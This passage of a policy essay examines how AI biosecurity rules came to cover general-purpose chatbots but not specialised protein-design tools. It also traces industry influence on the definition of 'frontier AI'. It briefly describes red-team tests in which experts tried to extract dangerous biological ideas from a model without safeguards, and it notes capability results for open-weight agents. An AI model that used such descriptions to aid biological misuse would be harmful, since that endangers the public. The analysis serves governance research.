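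Other researchers are finding similar overlaps. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes tests in which leading general-purpose models inferred features of proteins, such as their functional regions, from the sequence alone. The tests did not compare the models with specialised methods.

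Another approach is to combine general-purpose and specialised models. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to call on a built-in protein-folding component because they thought general-purpose models still lacked the abilities of biological ones. The training lowered the LLM's score on 350 general-knowledge questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. Developers who want a model that is good at everything may therefore keep some biological abilities in separate tools for a while.

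These results mean that the narrow definitions now cover more than their drafters intended. GPT-6.2 is plainly a general-purpose model, so OpenAI's promises at Seoul apply to its protein designs without any change to the footnote. Halstead expected something similar under the EU AI Act, where a model that combined an LLM with a biological tool would count as general-purpose even if the tool alone did not. OpenAI's tests have begun to reflect this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model has to invent and implement new methods for predicting properties such as enzyme function and protein stability.

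But the definitions also become harder to justify. GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion did about equally well on MotifBench, yet only GPT-6.2 is within the scope of the Seoul commitments. The university whose lawyer read the Seoul footnote could publish a protein-design model that outperformed GPT-6.2 without assessing it, while OpenAI would have to assess GPT-6.2 for help with biological weapons. The two models differ in reach, which might be a reason to treat them differently but is hardly a reason to ignore one of them.

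A government that looked only at general-purpose models would also have noticed this ability about three years after anyone could download it. RFdiffusion appeared in 2023, and OpenAI's public models came close to it on this benchmark in late 2026. By then, biologists had newer tools, including RFdiffusion3.

MotifBench also weakens the argument that the two kinds of AI need entirely separate tests, since OpenAI could score a chatbot and a specialised tool on the same task. The benchmark measures usefulness to science, not danger, but a government that develops a safety test for GPT-6's protein designs could probably use much of it to test RFdiffusion too.

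### Skilled users and tools nobody tested

The experts in ABLE used no AI assistant and still ran the design tool as well as the best LLM did. People like them could misuse an open biological tool without making any request that a chatbot might refuse. Experts would also benefit most from these tools because, as Halstead pointed out, some may advance the scientific frontier instead of lowering the skill needed. Testing how much chatbots help novices would not reveal the danger of misuse by experts.

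The best reply is that few people have the skill to misuse biological tools. Peppin and colleagues thought the risks from these tools were mostly limited to states and sophisticated users, which left fewer people to watch, and they knew of no case in which anyone had used one to cause actual harm. That is a fair reason to begin with novices, but a few skilled people might each do much more damage. Nobody has reliable estimates of how many such people there are or how much damage they could do, so the assumption that novices account for most of the added risk is a guess.

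Companies also tend to assume in their tests that attackers lack specialised knowledge. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version without the usual safeguards. It told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as such an attacker might. They concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. The result is reassuring about novices, but it doesn't show what a skilled attacker could get from the model, which these experts were among the best placed to test.

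The defence also does not cover tools from laboratories that no government or company tests. Most biological tools are free to download and have no documented safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that AI developers "are not positioned to monitor the broader ecosystem of biological tools". Developers can see what their own agents do with a tool, but not what happens when someone runs it on a private computer or connects it to another company's LLM.

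That LLM may also have open weights. The four open-weight models in ABLE did worse than the best closed ones on most tasks, but two of them, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, often failed because they stopped early. In the runs where they continued, they averaged 0.97 and 0.96 at running the design tool, above the experts' 0.86. Neither model's developer is among the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025. Someone could therefore pair an open LLM with an open protein tool without using any product that a signatory had promised to assess.

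### Testing one model at a time

Even for novices, the defence works only if testers give the chatbot the tools that a novice could give it, and they have seldom done so. Cai and colleagues noted that biosecurity assessments had mostly examined LLMs and biological models separately, and the published tests by the British and American institutes used conventional bioinformatics software. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its brief that combining LLMs with biological models could create abilities that testers would miss if they examined either alone, and asked for evaluations of both together.

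Deciding which tools to include is difficult. An agent that fails with one protein model might succeed with a better one, and there are more than a thousand biological tools to choose from. ABLE used only two, and its creators expect tests tied to particular tools to go out of date quickly. To get a realistic answer, testers have to know which tools are the most capable, which are easy to obtain and which could do harm, so they still need the survey of specialised tools that testing general-purpose models was supposed to make unnecessary.

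A test result can also become outdated when specialised tools improve. Suppose an institute tests a chatbot in March with the best protein tool available and finds little danger, and a university releases a much better tool in June. A novice could then do more with the same chatbot. Companies and institutes concentrate their tests around the release of a new LLM, so the new protein tool would not prompt them to test again.

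Some groundwork for combined tests is in place. SecureBio ran both its benchmarks on Inspect, the UK institute's software, which shows that a framework built for LLMs can accommodate biological tools. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report contracts for biological evaluation work from CAISI and the EU AI Office, and say that all leading companies have cited SecureBio's evaluations. They count specialised biological models, and help for people who are already experts, among the "hard cases" for 2026. They also describe the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world danger as an open question.

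### A proposal to look at biology models instead

Peppin and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the evidence of 2024. They recommended focusing on models developed specifically for biology, "rather than all general purpose AI models". They included LLMs in this group if developers had trained them to do well on relevant biological tasks, so they were classifying models by purpose rather than by whether they could chat.

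They first argued that the evidence of risk from chatbots was weak. They examined four studies of whether LLMs help people plan a biological attack. Three compared LLM users with people who had only the internet, and none of the three established a statistically significant benefit. They also stressed that getting information is an early step, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. They thought an LLM without specialised biological data or a connection to those later steps was unlikely to present a risk.

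This is a good argument against testing every general-purpose model for biological danger, but a weaker one for testing biology models instead. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current biology tools also posed a limited risk, noting that even AlphaFold's predictions were often less useful for drug design than structures determined by experiment. Four of the thirteen co-authors worked for companies that sell general-purpose models.

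Later evidence counters part of Peppin and colleagues' argument. The UK institute found that novices with a frontier model had much better odds of writing a feasible virology protocol than novices with only the internet. Peppin and colleagues also relied on research showing that general-purpose models struggled to beat specialised ones, but OpenAI's internal model has since beaten them on at least one protein-design benchmark. A rule limited to models built for biology would not have covered that model.

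Their recommendation fits one recent product well. OpenAI sells a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports tests of biological and chemical danger, including predictions of protein function, and describes limits on who can use the model. OpenAI assessed the model because of its intended use. However, the model is an LLM from a company that already had a safety framework, and a university with a protein model would need some other reason to do the same.

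Peppin and colleagues also asked researchers to consider how LLMs and biological tools interact with every stage of an attack, instead of measuring a model's biological abilities alone. That advice has held up better than their preference for biology models, because it does not require anyone to guess which kind of AI will matter. An assessor could start from an ability, such as designing a protein that binds a given target, and identify the systems that have it, which in this case would include GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion. The assessor could then ask who can get hold of those systems and what else an attacker would need.

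## How far companies shaped the scope

In the summer of 2023, AI companies and researchers who worked with them gave "frontier AI" its present meaning, and British officials then borrowed much of their wording. Because of that definition, the Seoul commitments cover GPT-6.2 but not RFdiffusion. Companies could also influence what governments studied by offering access to certain models, and through people who moved from industry into government or reviewed official reports.

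### Where the term came from

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, who researches responsible AI, complained that the British government had let the industry set its agenda. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". The blog Making Science Public (2023) found older uses. China's science minister had spoken of "frontier AI-related science issues" in March 2018, and Chinese researchers used the term in a 2019 article on medicine. In both cases, "frontier" meant only that the work was at the cutting edge.

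Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, replied to Stilgoe that the first proper definition he could find came from a paper with a few OpenAI co-authors but mostly others. The paper was *Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues on 6 July 2023. Of its 24 authors, four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research lab. Most of the others came from think tanks and universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that only a few were from OpenAI, but three of the first six authors, who did much of the writing, worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

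Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They excluded narrow models "even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities", such as models optimised to make compounds more toxic or pathogens more virulent. Unlike the companies at Seoul, they explained the exclusion, reasoning that the developer of such a model intends the harm or ought to foresee it, so narrower rules would suit these models better and courts could more easily hold the developer liable. They expected existing laws to cover most cases and said that closing any gaps was urgent.

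This reasoning works for a tool built to do harm, but not for RFdiffusion, whose developers wanted to help biologists and would be hard to blame for a stranger's misuse. Open protein models also share some of the problems that, according to Anderljung and colleagues, set frontier models apart, such as spreading quickly beyond anyone's control. Although their definition of frontier models excludes narrow models, some of their evidence comes from narrow models. One of their examples of rapid spread was AlphaFold 2, which other researchers reproduced and released as OpenFold about two years after DeepMind announced it. They also cited a narrow drug-discovery system to show that AI might help design chemical weapons.

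### How the wording travelled

On 26 July 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models without mentioning danger. The table compares this definition with the one in the July paper and two that the British government used that September.

| Date in 2023 | Who used it | Breadth | How advanced | Danger |
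|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | "foundation models" | "highly capable" | "could possess dangerous capabilities" |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | No equivalent |
| Early September | UK's Frontier AI Taskforce | "foundation models" | "highly capable" | "could have dangerous capabilities" |
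| 25 September | UK's guide to the summit | "general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | No equivalent for general-purpose models |

The Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, began in April as the Foundation Model Taskforce. When it changed its name in September, Making Science Public noticed that its definition of frontier AI nearly matched the wording of a GovAI blog post. Three people who had co-written the July paper wrote that post, and none of them worked for an AI company. The government therefore first borrowed from a think tank, although the think tank's paper also had company co-authors. GovAI also shared the results of a survey on best practices for AI companies widely with policymakers in Britain and the EU, according to its *Annual Report 2023*.

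Within weeks, the officials preparing the summit had adopted wording much closer to the Forum's. Both definitions include the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and compare a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. The definitions are too similar for this to be a coincidence, and the government had acknowledged drawing on companies' definitions.

Officials broadened the companies' definition, however. Read strictly, the Forum's definition covered only models better than anything that existed, so it would have left out GPT-4. By adding "match or", officials brought in products the leading companies were already selling. They also included dangerous narrow AI in the summit's scope, which neither the Forum nor Anderljung and colleagues had done.

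Dropping the reference to danger mattered more for specialised tools. Under the Taskforce's definition, officials had to ask whether a model could threaten public safety, which might have led them to consider dangerous models of other kinds. Under the summit's definition, they had only to judge how broad and how advanced a general-purpose model was. The Seoul footnote kept the summit's wording.

American officials may have borrowed from the same paper. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could start with models trained using a very large amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's order used that number in October, though the paper and the order may both have taken it from a common source. The order also set a much lower threshold for biological models, which the July paper had not proposed. Both governments adopted a scope that suited language models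 and added some coverage of specialised tools, but later texts dropped that coverage.

The order of the British consultations gave companies an advantage. According to the UK government, the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began talks with other countries and leading AI companies in early September. The Royal Society held its workshop on AI risks across the sciences on 25 October, a month after officials had published the definition and on the day they published the discussion paper that left out AlphaFold. Ministers did meet civil society groups in between, and scientists may have advised officials privately. Even government scientists seem to have been given a finished definition. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for its paper on future risks, which uses what it calls "the government's chosen definition"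 (GO-Science, 2023).

Narrow AI has remained an afterthought in some later proposals. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed outside audits of leading AI companies. One passage on which developers the audits should cover adds, in brackets, "possibly, particularly dangerous narrow AI systems".

### Access to models

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, its parent department employed one researcher who specialised in frontier AI. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report published on 7 September, he argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". He also reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce "deep model access".

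The companies' promise of access was voluntary, so each could decide which models to offer, when, and on what conditions, and could stop if it disliked the results. This gave officials a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they were testing, and to hire people and build software suited to the models on offer, which were chatbots. Hogarth wrote that an AI system "more capable at modelling biology" could increase biosecurity threats, a description that fits AlphaFold as well as GPT-4. He did not say whether DeepMind's promise covered AlphaFold.

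British and American testers probably concentrated first on Claude and OpenAI's models because the companies gave them access before release. Access does not explain why institutes tested Llama and DeepSeek's models but not the protein models ESM-2 or RFdiffusion, since anyone could download all of these. The British institute itself chose its compute criterion, which also favoured language models.

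Voluntary access gives companies influence but not complete control. An institute can publish an unfavourable result, and a company that withdrew afterwards would attract attention. But a company can influence the work without threatening anyone. If three companies offer their chatbots and no biology laboratory offers anything, a new and understaffed institute will naturally begin with the chatbots.

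### Staff and reviewers

Hogarth recruited researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from AI safety organisations. One of his advisers, Paul Christiano, had run OpenAI's team on aligning language models. Divya Siddarth, a co-author of the July paper, came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Jade Leung, who was at OpenAI when she helped lead the July paper, later became the institute's chief technology officer.

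These moves do not show that anyone served a former employer. The department's conflict-of-interest rules applied to every appointment, and a government that wants to test language models has to hire people who understand them. Some of the recruits had spent years worrying about the technology. A more likely effect is that people look for danger in the systems they know. The Taskforce's seven initial advisers included AI researchers, security officials and a family doctor, but none whose listed role concerned biological tools, and none of the partner organisations Hogarth named was a biology laboratory.

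The people who wrote the July paper did not act as a bloc either. Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, was on the panel that commented on the British discussion paper. A year later, she co-wrote the review that recommended concentrating on biology models instead of all general-purpose ones. Jess Whittlestone, another of the first six authors, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which later pressed the government to assess biological tools.

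Companies also reviewed drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists 18 industry reviewers. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the Seoul commitments. The others included the consultancy Deloitte and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the draft, including RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had just produced the Global Risk Index for biological tools, and Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association. Four of the July paper's authors were among the informal reviewers.

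Industry reviewers had little opportunity to set the Report's scope, because they saw a consolidated draft after the writers had decided what to cover. They could have asked for changes to the passages on biological tools, but those passages grew between editions, and the writers had full discretion over the content. It would be fairer to say that companies influenced the text without controlling it than to claim, as the UK government did on its page for the 2025 edition, that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Officials had chosen the subject, and on the same page the government called the input of industry leaders valuable and said the writers included feedback where needed.

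Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objected that the 2025 edition listed risks without explaining how the writers had chosen them or whether the list was complete. He attributed the technical framing of AI safety to the dominance of software engineers and computer scientists in the field, many of whom have never worked for a large AI company. Their dominance could help explain why a group independent of industry might still concentrate on the models that industry was discussing. Dobbe later became an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

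### The critics' case and the replies

Some of the objections concern the term "frontier AI" itself. Helfrich (2024) argued in *The harms of terminology* that people should reject it. Making Science Public pointed out that "frontier" recalls the American West and space exploration, so the word can suggest adventure as well as danger. A government that adopts a company's flattering name for its products may also come to see those products as the ones that matter.

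In *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues asked who set the agenda for frontier AI and who controlled the means of producing it. They thought these questions were more fundamental than testing before release, which had taken up much of the discussion at Bletchley. They also found the meetings' results, mainly voluntary commitments and safety institutes with few powers, far too small for the historic danger politicians had described. The summit did little to dispel the impression of closeness to industry. Its second day ended with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in conversation with Elon Musk, which CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* called a "representative conclusion".

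A more specific danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, described how this might happen with AI. He told Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that policymakers would have to rely on companies for knowledge of a new technology and that "regulators will always be behind". He thought policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

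One objection to the idea that companies shaped the scope to avoid oversight is that the focus on frontier models drew attention to them. A firm trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to define the dangerous category so that it included its own main products and left out everyone else's protein models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation would probably not be enough, and considered registration, reporting and licences for frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also discusses requiring frontier developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the declaration's statement that developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility, and noted that these were mostly well-resourced technology companies.

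Capture theorists argue that licences can protect established firms from smaller competitors. That might explain why OpenAI would favour strict rules for language models, but it does not explain why OpenAI would want to exempt a university's protein model, which was no threat to its business in 2023. Google and Meta had their own biology models, so they had more to gain from the exemption.

The critics have a better argument in how governments used the July paper. The Seoul commitments adopted a similarly narrow scope but contained no licences or penalties. The European Union and California have since made some duties compulsory, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary. Companies gained a definition that identified them as the leading firms, and for several years they faced few of the obligations that the paper had proposed to attach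 to it. This could be the result of lobbying or of politicians' reluctance to regulate a fast-growing industry.

Some critics thought the emphasis on frontier models drew attention away from harm already happening. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, pointed to AI in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance, which researchers had found to be inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour. Much of this software is narrow. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took the risks of frontier AI seriously, agreed that work on them "must not detract" from dealing with such harms. The British government answered that other bodies were handling them.

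This complaint resembles the one about biological tools, but the two would lead to different priorities. Sharkey saw no evidence of an existential threat from AI, and Stilgoe called the risks discussed at Bletchley mostly imaginary. If they had set the agenda, governments might have tested face-recognition software and still ignored RFdiffusion. People who wanted governments to examine catastrophic risks from narrow AI lacked broad support, because critics like Sharkey and Stilgoe doubted catastrophic risks and most people worried about catastrophe focused on general-purpose models.

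### Lobbying, or the only subject on offer

Companies may have influenced the scope by asking officials to leave specialised tools out. Or they may simply have been the only developers who offered models, lent expertise and published assessments, so officials studied their models without anyone asking for an exclusion. Stricter rules on meetings and conflicts of interest would help against such lobbying, but would not bring protein designers into the discussion.

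Two points favour the second explanation. The British government added narrow AI to the summit's scope after its talks with companies had begun, which would be unlikely if companies had successfully lobbied against it. Officials could also have their own reasons to focus on frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting there partly because few firms build it, so governments can oversee it without greatly increasing their own capacity.

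The word "frontier" also had supporters outside industry. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, advised people trying to improve government policy on AI risk to avoid terms with needlessly negative connotations for their audience. Many of these people feared catastrophe from advanced general-purpose AI and would have wanted governments to concentrate on it whatever the companies thought. Some worked at the companies and others at GovAI or in the Taskforce, so their shared outlook could look much like corporate influence to outsiders.

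The best evidence for lobbying is that the Bletchley Declaration's clause on narrow AI is missing from the Seoul text, which needed the agreement of the companies that signed it. Successive drafts of the Seoul text, with comments from each company and government, would show whether the clause was ever included and, if so, who removed it. Drafts of the Bletchley Declaration would show who proposed including narrow AI and whether anyone resisted. The drafts must have existed, since dozens of parties agreed on the final wording.

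Notes from Clifford and Black's talks with companies would help too. The UK government announced the talks but not what the participants said. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but these describe each meeting in only a few words, and neither man was a minister. Anyone can request fuller records under the Freedom of Information Act, although officials may withhold material on policymaking or commercial secrets. The access agreements between institutes and companies would show whether anyone had asked for a biology model and been refused.

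The reviewers' comments and the writers' answers would help show how far companies shaped the scope of the International AI Safety Report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which Bengio modeled the Report, publishes both for its own assessments. The Report's 2026 edition names the companies that reviewed it but does not reproduce their comments.

The drafts from Seoul would be the most useful evidence. If they showed that Google or Meta had asked officials to delete the clause, that would be direct evidence of lobbying. If they showed that a British official had copied the definition from the previous October's discussion paper and nobody had objected, the omission would be due more to habit.
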